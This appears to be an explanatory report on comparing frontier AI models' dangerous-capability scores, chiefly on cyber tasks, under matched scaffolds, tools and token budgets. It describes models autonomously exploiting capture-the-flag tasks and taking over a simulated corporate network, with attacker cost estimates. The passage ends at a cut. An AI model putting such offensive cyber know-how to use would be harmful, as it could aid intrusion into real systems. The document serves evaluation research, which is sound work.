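# Comparing the capabilities of frontier AI models under matched compute, tools and scaffolding

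## What a capability score measures and how two scores are compared

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network without human help. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes run them to keep track of what the technology can do. Both use the scores to compare one company's model with another's, a new model with its predecessor, or a model with a level of capability that counts as dangerous. But a score also depends on the software around the model, the tools it can use, the amount of computation it is allowed and the machines it works on. Evaluators therefore often give every model the same software, tools and computation limit. This makes the comparison fairer but not completely fair, because the same set-up may bring out more of one model's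 ability than of another's.

### One cyber task from start to score

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, has built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by AISI in April 2026, reports results from ten runs by Anthropic's Mythos Preview (a run is one attempt at one task). The model took over the whole network in three of the ten runs and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, each roughly a short word or part of one.

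A smaller task shows more clearly what happens during a run. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 tasks from capture-the-flag competitions, in which a contestant must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a secret string, the flag. In one task, the model must get past a login server that requires one-time passwords. The model receives copies of the server's files. One file leaks a username and password, and another contains a programming error that makes the server accept a simple true-or-false value in place of the one-time password. The copies contain only a dummy flag, so the model must attack the server itself to get the real one.

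The model then works in a loop. It reads its instructions and recent history and writes a response that contains one command. The surrounding software runs the command on an isolated Linux machine and adds the output to the history. Cybench's version of the software keeps only the last three exchanges. The loop stops when the model submits an answer or reaches the maximum number of rounds. A program checks the answer against the flag and gives 1 or 0. A model that found the leaked password but missed the programming error gets 0, unless the evaluator splits the task into subtasks for partial credit, as Zhang and colleagues also did.

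The evaluator chooses nearly everything in this description except the model. The scaffold is the software that prompts the model, runs its tool calls, manages its memory and determines when to stop. The tools here are essentially a command line; other tests add a Python interpreter or a web browser. The token budget is the most tokens a model may use on one attempt, and it matters which tokens count. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI's budget of 100 million covers input, output and reasoning tokens. Reasoning tokens are text that a model writes for itself before it answers or acts. The environment is the set of machines, files and connections on which the commands take effect. Nobody defends the systems in AISI's network, and a model is not penalized for an action that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore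 declines to say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended network.

These dependencies fit in one line:

y = f(M, S, T, B, E)

Here y is the score, M the model, S the scaffold, T the tools, B the budget and E the environment. The number of attempts, the feedback during a run and the scoring rule are also inputs, omitted for brevity. The evaluator fixes every input except M, and these fixed inputs make up the protocol, p, so y = f(M, p). The effect of each input depends on the others, so the score is not a sum of separate contributions. Ten million extra tokens don't help a model if the scaffold halts after fifteen commands, and a long memory helps little on a task that takes three commands.

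Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, mostly by searching for a better p. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as prompting the model to break a task down, giving it tools, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise one another. AISI adds that such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Under-elicitation occurs when a protocol fails to bring out a capability and the model scores below what it could reach. McFadyen and colleagues liken a test with a small budget and a single submission to examining a human expert under severe time pressure. Success in a sound test shows that a model can do the task, but a model that fails may still be able to do it under another protocol.

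### When the protocol became part of the result

Older tests mostly involved no tools or scaffold. GPQA-Diamond, for example, is a set of 198 expert-level science questions, each with four possible answers, which the model answers without tools or an environment. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many such tests, found that popular evaluation libraries use different prompt wording and randomness settings. When it varied both for one open model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, no more than the scatter it saw with a single implementation. On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, where a model must use tools to repair real software, changing only the scaffold moved the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Neither test measures a dangerous capability, but the software-repair test has the same loop of commands and outputs as a cyber task, so there is good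 reason to expect scaffold effects in cyber tests too, though not necessarily of the same size.

Dangerous-capability testing changed in the same way. Shevlane and colleagues proposed a framework for evaluating extreme risks, which Phuong and colleagues turned into tests of cyber attack, self-proliferation and self-reasoning, according to *FUSE* (2026). AISI began in 2023 by probing models in chat, moved on to capture-the-flag tasks and then built whole networks. METR (2024), a non-profit evaluator, warned that testers can easily get misleading results if they don't deliberately try to elicit a model's capabilities. It also noted that tests written in advance for any model are harder to design and interpret than tests that follow one model's strengths and weaknesses, which is still a problem. In Cybench, a richer terminal and web search raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score and lowered GPT-4o's.

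NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) examined nine tests of agents, meaning models that act through tools over many steps, and found only two on which anyone had run four or more of the models under study with the same scaffold. Even the best-practice document that the international network of government institutes issued in July 2026 (NAAIMES, 2026) leaves out agent evaluations, because scaffold design, sandbox configuration and agent reliability raise further questions of method.

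### The same protocol, or the best one for each model

There are two ways to compare model A with model B. A common-protocol comparison picks one p and sets f(A, p) against f(B, p). A best-effort comparison tries several protocols on each model and keeps the highest score:

best(M) = the maximum of f(M, p) over all protocols p that the evaluator tried on M

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, argue for the common protocol because, if models A and B ran in different scaffolds, nobody can tell whether a gap in their scores comes from the models or the scaffolds. They compare the protocol to a wind tunnel, which holds air density, temperature and flow speed constant so that only the shape of the wing varies. They also distinguish between asking which model contributes more in a fixed scaffold and asking which finished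 product performs best. Epoch AI similarly advises that a standard scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, but that finding the limit of current capability requires testing the leading commercial products.

The two methods can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose model A solves 50% of the tasks in scaffold 1 and 45% in scaffold 2, while model B solves 40% and 60%. An evaluator who standardises on scaffold 1 reports that A leads by ten points. A best-effort comparison uses each model's higher score, 50% for A and 60% for B, so B leads by ten. All the scores are accurate, but an evaluator who uses only scaffold 1 cannot see that B gains from scaffold 2 and A loses a little. Kapoor and colleagues found this pattern in real models on a web-browsing test, where Anthropic's Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's models with another.

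The wind tunnel analogy becomes misleading beyond this point. If one wing is better at low speed and the other at high speed, a test at one fixed speed shows only which is better at that speed. Zhu and colleagues recognize this problem in commercial products. They write that running a rival's model in one vendor's product measures how well that model tolerates a design made for another. Their solution is a neutral scaffold, but an evaluator has to test whether a given scaffold is neutral between two models, because adopting it as the standard doesn't make it so. McFadyen and colleagues, who used a common protocol, concede that comparability does not guarantee full elicitation.

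Effort is hard to equalise in best-effort comparisons. For its study of time horizons (the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate), METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and did less for the others, as Starace (2026) notes in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. A model with more trials also has an advantage from chance alone, because the highest of twenty noisy scores will tend to exceed the highest of three even if all the protocols are equally good. Epoch AI also warns that a scaffold customised for each model may end up fitted to the test.

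### What the comparison is for

Which method is right depends on the question, and evaluators use comparisons for at least three.

One question is how much progress this generation has made over the last. AISI regards repeated evaluations as essential for tracking capabilities over time. For this purpose, the difference f(new, p) minus f(old, p) matters more than the absolute level. A common protocol is the natural choice, as long as it treats both generations alike.

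To judge a model against a risk threshold, evaluators need to know whether it reaches that threshold under any protocol an attacker might plausibly use, regardless of how other models score. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) describes a capability threshold as the level at which a capability becomes dangerous, and says evaluators must agree on it when they design the evaluation, not while they are looking at results. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines the target of elicitation as the capability accessible with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says testers should be able to add tools and scaffolding, and to train the model further.

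The third use is to estimate what a particular actor could achieve. AISI points out that malicious actors differ in technical skill, knowledge of the field and access to computing power. In the notation above, the evaluator looks for the highest f(M, p) among the protocols that the actor could build and pay for. Suppose two models both break into a network, one after 2 million tokens and the other after 90 million. Both pass a threshold test with a budget of 100 million tokens, but many more people could afford the first break-in. McFadyen and colleagues similarly say that results at large budgets are informative about well-resourced actors, and results at small budgets about misuse by people with few resources.

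In a threshold test, understating a model's ability is more dangerous than overstating it. If the test overstates the ability, the developer adds unnecessary safeguards or delays a release unnecessarily, which is a real harm, but further testing can reverse it. Under-elicitation can lead a developer to release a dangerous model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a case in which a developer deploys a model widely and someone later discovers a new technique, which shows that the safeguards were too weak for what the model could do all along. *The Elicitation Game* notes that hidden capabilities have come to light in numerous cases, sometimes long after a model's release. A developer that has published the model's weights can't take them back.

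This does not tell an evaluator when to stop. The DeepMind paper acknowledges that some further improvement is always possible, and says that outdoing every likely attacker is probably too conservative a standard. Developers tend to be vague about when to stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's policy 50% on this criterion because the policy lists elicitation techniques but never relates them to the effort real attackers would make.

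### Noise, shared bias and model-specific bias

For a ranking or a trend, the size of an error matters less than whether it is the same for both models. Write the score that an evaluator observes as

observed(M) = c(M) − b − d(M) + noise

where c(M) is the score the model could reach with good elicitation, b is a shortfall that the protocol imposes on every model, and d(M) is a further shortfall that falls on model M in particular. Subtract the score of B from that of A and b disappears. What remains is the true gap, minus the difference between d(A) and d(B), plus noise.

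In the invented figures below, A could reach 75 and B 65, and the danger threshold lies at 60.

| Invented case | Score of A | Score of B | Who leads | At or above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full elicitation, no noise | 75 | 65 | A by 10 | both |
| Noise only, one unlucky pass | 66 | 70 | B by 4 | both |
| Shared bias of 20 | 55 | 45 | A by 10 | neither |
| Model-specific bias: 25 for A, 10 for B | 50 | 55 | B by 5 | neither |

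Noise can reverse a ranking, but averaging over repeated runs reduces it. If scores vary from one pass through the tasks to the next in roughly a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 8 points, a single pass for each model puts B ahead about one time in five. With sixteen passes for each, the standard error of each average is 2 points, and B comes out ahead about once in five thousand comparisons. Real cyber tests are noisy enough for this to matter. If Mythos Preview's true chance of taking over AISI's network is the 30% that ten runs suggest, an evaluator who made only one run would have had a 70% chance of seeing it fail. However, more passes through the same tasks do not make the tasks more representative. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* addresses how to measure such uncertainty.

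Averaging does not remove a bias shared by the models being compared, but the bias does not change their ranking either. An evaluator interested only in the gap between two generations can tolerate it. When scores are compared with a threshold, shared bias is as harmful as any other error, and in the table it causes two dangerous models to be missed.

Of the three, only model-specific bias both persists after averaging and reverses the ranking. After a thousand passes, A would still score 50 and B 55, with a very small margin of error around the wrong result. Even an instruction given to every model can cause such a bias, by lowering some models' scores more than others'. The prompt for AssistantBench, which tests web research rather than dangerous capability, asks models not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, then withheld answers even when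 they had found the right information, because they were not sure it was sufficient.

A token budget can have the same effect. McFadyen and colleagues report that fixed budgets can increasingly understate capability as models advance, because newer models make better use of a large budget. An evaluator who kept the same small budget every year for consistency would then underestimate each new generation by more than the last, and so underestimate progress.

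## Units for matching compute: tokens, money, time and hardware

Evaluators match models' budgets in tokens, turns, minutes, dollars or, occasionally, arithmetic operations. Two models with equal amounts of one usually have unequal amounts of the others, so the choice of unit can favour one model.

### Tokens

A token limit is easy to enforce and does not change with prices or server load. But the same number of tokens can cover different amounts of text, because models can use different tokenisers, the components that split text into tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a rough rate of four characters per token in English and notes that the exact count varies with language and type of content. Suppose one model's tokeniser averages four characters per token on the code and logs of a cyber task, and another's averages three. A budget of 10 million tokens then covers 40 million characters for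 the first model and 30 million for the second.

Those rates are invented, and good measurements of the real differences are scarce. One hint comes from Anthropic's price list, where the definition of the command-line tool counts as 244 input tokens on Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models but 325, a third more, on Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Anthropic doesn't explain the increase, which could come from a new tokeniser or a longer definition.

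A bigger problem is that some tokens take much more computation than others. A model in a scaffold processes its whole history again on every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens of commands and output, the model processes about 200,000 tokens on turn 100 and 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 10 million, over all hundred turns. Only 200,000 of those are new. Providers avoid most of the repeated work by caching and reusing the intermediate results for text they have already processed, so a cached token needs far less computation than a new one. New input also takes less hardware time per token than output, because the hardware can process a whole prompt in parallel but has to generate the answer one token at a time. Reasoning tokens take as much computation as any other output, even if the evaluator never sees them.

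A limit on total tokens, such as AISI's, counts every token equally, whether the model reads it or writes it. A model that takes many short turns uses most of its allowance rereading the history. A model that reasons at length over a few turns gets more computation from the same total, because it uses more of its allowance on output, which takes more computation per token. Counting only output would remove this problem but would put no limit on rereading, however long the history grew.

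### Turns and minutes

A turn limit equalises how often a model can see the result of an action and respond to it, but not what the model does in each turn. One model may list the files in a folder, while another writes a script that scans every machine on the network and tries a list of passwords on each. The amount of reasoning varies too. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call to the model, so two models that had each made 50 calls could differ by up to 800,000 reasoning tokens.

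Time limits have a different weakness because a model's speed depends partly on who serves it and how. In three hours, a model can write 540,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second, or 1.6 million at 150. Anthropic sells a faster mode of Claude Opus 5.5 for twice the normal price. SpaceXSI's price list, *Pricing*, describes Grok 4.7 Fast as the same model as Grok 4.7 on faster infrastructure, also at double the price. Under a time limit, an evaluator who paid for the faster version would probably get a higher score from the same model. Server load also adds noise. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their timing data may not represent real use, because they ran so many evaluations in parallel that providers' rate limits could have slowed some of them.

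Comparing published results often requires converting one kind of limit into another. McFadyen and colleagues converted the limits on two software benchmarks into tokens. Terminal-Bench sets a time limit for each task, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, and published SWE-Bench Pro results use limits of 50 to 250 turns. The researchers ran the benchmarks with much larger budgets and counted the tokens each run had used when it reached the published limit. They averaged these counts for each model, then took the median across models. The 3.3-hour limit came to about 7.3 million tokens and the 250-turn limit to about 16 million.

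The lower ends of the two ranges show that tokens have no fixed exchange rate with turns or time. A limit of 50 turns corresponded to 473,000 tokens, or about 9,500 per permitted turn, while a limit of 250 turns corresponded to 64,000 per permitted turn. Growing histories would produce this pattern, since the model rereads far more text on late turns than on early ones. Tokens per minute fell as the time limit rose. A 10-minute limit corresponded to 932,000 tokens, or about 93,000 per minute, while a 3.3-hour limit corresponded to roughly 37,000 per minute, probably because many runs had finished well before the longer limit.

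These conversions are good enough for marking a typical budget on a graph, as McFadyen and colleagues did, but they would be a poor basis for setting equal budgets. A median across models hides differences in speed between models, and the figures depend on the scaffold, effort settings and serving speeds of those runs. The 7.3 million figure also describes the longest time limit, while the median limit on Terminal-Bench is 15 minutes. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the researchers placed a published limit of 64,000 output tokens on their scale of total tokens without adjusting it. This makes little difference when a model answers a short question without tools, but it would be a serious error for an agent that rereads a long history.

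Published results often give no limit to convert from one unit to another. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources of such results and found no token limit in 42, no time limit in 47 and no turn limit in 57.

### Money

Money puts input, output and cached tokens on one scale, and everyone who uses a model through its provider pays in it. In October 2026, Anthropic listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, while SpaceXSI listed Grok 4.7 at $2 and $6. The Opus price was the same in November, and Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just launched its most powerful Claude ahead of its IPO* listed the newer Fable 5.2 at twice that price, $8 and $40.

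A run with 8 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens, without caching, costs 8 × $4 + 2 × $20 = $72 with Opus and 8 × $2 + 2 × $6 = $28 with Grok. Matching the models by tokens therefore gives Opus more than two and a half times as much money. If an evaluator instead gave both models $72, Grok could use 10 million × 72/28, or about 25.7 million tokens in the same proportions.

That ratio depends heavily on the kind of run:

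| Invented run of 10 million tokens | Opus 5.5 | Grok 4.7 | Tokens Grok gets for the Opus price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8M input, 2M output, no caching | $72.00 | $28.00 | 25.7M |
| The same, with every prompt at 200,000 tokens or more | $72.00 | $56.00 | 12.9M |
| 9.8M input, of which 9.5M cached, and 0.2M output | $7.40 | $6.55 | 11.3M |

In the second row, the cost of the Grok run doubles because SpaceXSI charges twice as much for every token in a request once the prompt reaches 200,000 tokens. Anthropic charges the same rate for Opus 5.5 at any length. The third row is closer to a long agent run, in which most of the input is history the model has already processed. Cached tokens cost $0.20 per million for Opus and $0.50 for Grok, so Grok's large price advantage almost disappears. The Opus figure in that row includes Anthropic's charge of $5 per million tokens for storing the other 300,000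 input tokens in the cache. Evaluators can't work out what an equal spend will buy until they have measured how many tokens of each kind the models use in the runs.

Prices can also change while the model and its computation stay the same. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. Google doubled the price of Gemini 4 Argon on 1 December, when its introductory rate ended (Faisal 2026, *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End*). Before the increase, Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reported that Argon matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a composite index of benchmarks at 60% of the cost per task. If nothing else changed, Argon cost 20% more per task than Astra after the increase.

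List prices include the provider's profit margin, which outsiders don't know, and large customers may pay less. Anthropic negotiates volume discounts case by case and halves the price for customers who submit requests in batches and wait for the results. The batch discount is of little use to an attacker whose model needs hundreds of responses in sequence. A published price cut is also a poor guide to what a task will cost. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026), when Anthropic replaced Opus 5 with Opus 5.5, it cut the prices of input and output by 20% and cached input by 60%, and estimated that a typical user's costs would fall by 40%.

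### Cost as a result

An evaluator can also let spending differ between models and publish it next to the score. Kapoor and colleagues do this in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which records the tokens used in every run and prices them at the list rates of 24 September 2025. For each of nine benchmarks, HAL plots accuracy against cost and draws a frontier through the models with the best accuracy at a given budget. Sending 30% of tasks to one agent and 70% to another gives a cost and an accuracy between theirs, so a model is on the frontier only if it beats such mixtures of other agents.

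Higher spending often did not improve scores. The most expensive run was on the cost-accuracy frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. On a web-browsing test, GPT-5 in one scaffold cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in another cost $1,577, though their scores differed by only two percentage points. Part of the cost difference comes from the scaffolds, which vary widely in how many tokens they use.

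Measuring efficiency in tokens instead of dollars changed which models looked efficient. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in one of the eight benchmarks it was tested on when they used dollars, and in three when they used tokens. Its tokens were expensive, at $15 per million for input and $75 per million for output, but it was not especially wasteful with them.

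HAL's figures come from 2025 models doing ordinary tasks, and it has no cyber benchmark, so its ratios should not be carried over to dangerous-capability tests. The method transfers more easily, but a model can be on the frontier because it is cheap rather than strong. Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, was on the frontier in seven of the nine benchmarks. For a test of dangerous capability, the highest scores matter at least as much as the frontier. Cost can also keep a model out of the test. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Opus 4.1 on the web-browsing benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

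### Computation and hardware

Counting arithmetic operations would avoid prices and tokenisers altogether. A language model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training, and to generate a token it uses each active parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition:

operations per generated token ≈ 2 × active parameters

Many large models send each token through only part of the network, so the computation per token depends on active parameters, not total parameters. A model with 50 billion active parameters needs about 100 billion operations per token, and a model with 10 billion needs about 20 billion, so with equal token budgets the first model uses about five times as much computation.

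The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates the new token to all the earlier ones. In a standard design, attention adds about 4 × layers × width × context length operations per token, where width is the size of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. A hypothetical model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and about 48 billion parameters, all active, would need about 97 billion operations per token for the parameters. Attention would add 2 billion with 1,000 tokens of context and 197 billion with 100,000. The formula is therefore nearly exact for a short question but too low by a factor of three late in a long cyber run. Many newer designs reduce the computation attention needs, so the correction differs from model to model.

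Evaluators cannot use the formula for most of the models that matter in dangerous-capability testing, because the developers keep the models' sizes secret. For example, *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* lists the parameter count and architecture of Claude Opus 4.5 as undisclosed. Estimating a model's size from its price would bring back the problems of using money as the unit. The formula does work for models with published weights, and evaluators can also measure hardware time directly for those models. However, hours on a chip are an imperfect measure of computation, because they also depend on the type of chip, the numerical precision and how many requests the chip handles at once.

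### Reasoning-effort labels

Providers also offer an effort setting, which looks like a unit of compute. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes it as a way for customers to "optimize for intelligence or conserve tokens". On Opus 4.5, the setting affected how many tokens the model used for answers and tool calls as well as for reasoning.

Reasoning-effort labels such as "high" have no common scale. In HAL, Kapoor and colleagues allowed Anthropic's models 4,096 reasoning tokens at "high", the default in the software they used. OpenAI did not disclose how many tokens its levels allowed. McFadyen and colleagues set Anthropic's models to "xhigh" and OpenAI's to "high", and gave both the same limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. The equal limit is more informative than the labels, but it is only a ceiling, so one model may regularly reach it while another stops after 2,000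 tokens.

Suppose model A uses 30,000 tokens per task at "high", and model B uses 10,000 at "high" and 28,000 at "max". If the evaluator sets both to "high", A uses three times as many tokens as B. Matching their token use means comparing A at "high" with B at "max". The only way to find such pairs is to run each model at several settings and count the tokens. Counting also catches settings that never reach the model. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b through a reseller, one of the companies serving the model did not receive the effort setting correctly, and all three levels performed the same.

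A model's highest effort setting isn't always its most accurate. Kapoor and colleagues compared higher and lower effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and in 21 of them higher effort either didn't improve accuracy or reduced it. Those were older models, and for the Anthropic ones "high" was a small allowance by current standards, so the proportion may well differ now. The result is still a reason to test the settings before running every model at its maximum.

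### Which unit for which comparison

Tokens are usually the best available unit for measuring progress between model generations, provided that the evaluator records input, cached input, output and reasoning tokens separately and checks whether the tokeniser has changed. Prices and serving speeds can change for reasons unrelated to a model's ability, so comparing models at a fixed budget or time limit would mix improvements in the model with improvements in the provider's service. If the models' weights are public, the amount of computation is a better unit than tokens.

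In a threshold test, the choice of unit matters less than whether the limit stops a model that would otherwise have succeeded. The simplest choice is a generous token limit, which the evaluator can convert into money to see whether a plausible attacker could afford it. At the Opus 5.5 prices above, using all 100 million tokens that AISI allows would cost $720 with the first mix in the table and $74 with the last. An ordinary criminal could afford either amount, although repeated attempts would multiply the cost.

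Money is the natural unit for estimating what a particular actor could achieve, and it should be calculated at the prices that actor would face. For a group that runs an open model on its own machines, the equivalent is hardware hours. The estimate should also include time if defenders might notice the attack, because an attacker who can afford a faster service may finish before the defenders respond.

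## How the size and use of a token budget change the result

An evaluator who limits models by tokens must decide how many to allow and how a model may use them. Either decision can change which of two models scores higher, even if both get the same allowance. The broadest experiment on this is the AISI study by McFadyen and colleagues, published in June 2026. Most of its tasks are ordinary coding, mathematics and exam problems, but it also analyses AISI's cyber tests.

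### A curve instead of a single score

The study tested each of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on five benchmarks: Terminal-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics problems) and HealthBench (clinical reasoning). The token caps covered input, output and reasoning tokens and ranged from 5 million per run on Humanity's Last Exam to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro.

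All six models used the same simple scaffold. When the history passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary written by the model, a step called compaction. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition, the scaffold confirmed only that it had saved the answer. In the other, it returned whether the answer was correct (on HealthBench, how many points it earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. There were five runs per task in each condition, for a total of almost 24,000 runs.

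McFadyen and colleagues added results that AISI had already collected from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with a cap of 50 million tokens, and from five models on The Last Ones, with a cap of 100 million. Those runs used a similar protocol, in which the models learned whether they had succeeded, but were not part of the controlled experiment.

A capability curve plots a model's score against the compute it was allowed to use. For run i, let s be the final score and κ the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. The curve for the run is

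S_i(t) = s_i × 1(κ_i ≤ t)

where 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The model's curve, S(t), is the average over all its runs. Suppose a model makes five runs at one task with a cap of 10 million tokens. Three succeed, after 0.6 million, 2 million and 7 million tokens, and two never do. Then S(t) is 0 for budgets below 0.6 million, 20% from there, 40% from 2 million and 60% from 7 million.

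This method needs fewer runs, because one long set gives a score for every smaller budget. But the model worked under the large cap throughout, and a model that knew it had only a million tokens might explore less and commit to an answer sooner. *OpenRUA* (2026), a study of AI agents that control robots, likewise notes that its curves show when the recorded runs succeeded, not how the agent would have worked under each smaller budget.

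To judge whether a curve is still rising when the budget runs out, McFadyen and colleagues calculate its slope over the last doubling:

slope at the cap = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

A model that solves 50% of tasks within 5 million tokens and 53% within 10 million has a slope of 3/0.301, or about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A slope below 1 point counts as a plateau, which is a strict standard. Each model made 355 capture-the-flag runs, so two successes in the second half of the budget would give a slope of 1.9, enough to count as "still rising".

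Which model scores higher can depend on the token budget. In this invented example, model A solves 30% of tasks with 1 million tokens and gains 8 percentage points with every tenfold increase, while model B solves 18% and gains 20 points. They tie at 10 million tokens, and model B leads above that.

| Tokens allowed to each model | Model A | Model B | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 33% | 26% | A by 7 |
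| 10 million | 38% | 38% | neither |
| 50 million | 44% | 52% | B by 8 |

Every row is a fair comparison in that both models have the same budget. If the danger threshold is 50%, B reaches it at about 40 million tokens. An evaluator who stops at 10 million has no reason to think B is the more dangerous model unless they look at the slopes.

*AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write useful training tasks for other models, measured a similar reversal. With 45 minutes per task, Kimi K3 scored 0.31 on material from AutomationBench and 0.18 on material from Terminal-Bench-Science. With 180 minutes, it scored highest on Terminal-Bench-Science. This reversal is between kinds of task for a single model, but it also happens because extra budget changes some scores much more than others.

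### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues compared each score at their cap with the score at a budget typical of published results, averaging over the six models and both feedback conditions. For the two software benchmarks, they started from the top of the usual budget range. The last column below shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Cap | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
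|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1M | 10M | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16M | 30M | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The spreads on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are almost as large as the gains, so the average gain is a poor guide to any one model's gain. FrontierMath also had only twelve tasks in this study. Terminal-Bench gained almost as much per tenfold increase in budget as FrontierMath, but it looks unresponsive in the fourth column because its budget rose by only about 40%. HealthBench gained only a third of a point from a budget more than 600 times as large.

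AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a blog post about the same work, reports an improvement of about 25% on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, without specifying whether this is relative or in percentage points. This figure differs from those in the table because it measures the gain from 1 million tokens to 10 million, while the table starts at 7.3 million and 16 million, by which point the models have already made most of their gains. An evaluator who allows only 1 million tokens on such tasks will therefore underestimate the models' capabilities considerably, while one who allows 16 million will underestimate them only slightly.

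### Cyber tasks

Larger token budgets greatly improve models' performance on cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes experiments by AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models. AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens on a selection of its private tasks, and Irregular gave them up to 1,000 turns on its own. Models from before November 2025 and models from that month both improved with larger budgets, and the newer models improved more. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, but the older models had the same type of scaffold and benefited less.

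The success rates AISI measured rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the token budget. To show how this could affect a threshold, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, gaining another 25 points would take a budget of 1.25 billion tokens.

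*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, explains the steady rise task by task. Successful runs on a given task use fairly similar numbers of tokens, measured on a logarithmic scale, so the curve for that task is close to a step, with almost no success below a certain budget and then a steep rise. A benchmark contains many tasks with steps at different budgets, and their average looks like a smooth slope. Doubling the budget mostly adds successes on tasks whose steps lie just beyond the old limit, but the smooth average doesn't show which tasks those will be.

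Large runs were not expensive. With the 50-million-token cap, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and all cost less than $60. Irregular's typical runs cost up to $20, though some on the hardest tasks approached $100. Irregular proposes measuring what an attack would cost by the cost per success, which is total spending on all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose runs stopped at 2 million tokens cost $0.50 and succeed 1% of the time, runs stopped at 10 million cost $2 and succeed 10% of the time, and runs stopped at 50 million cost $8 and succeed 20% of the time. The costs per success are then $50, $20 and $40. AISI and Irregular found in their own data that cost per success falls and then rises as the budget grows. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the cheapest for an attacker, but a threshold test needs a larger one because the success rate is still rising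 at that point.

AISI found that no model completed the attack on The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this network and on a seven-step attack against an industrial control system. It reports that performance did not plateau as the budget grew. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested was also still improving at 100 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version took over the network in six of ten attempts and that GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten.

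In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, the curves of two models on The Last Ones flattened before 100 million tokens. The newer Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the attack, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got stuck early. A curve can therefore flatten near the top of the test or near the bottom.

### Time horizons at two budgets

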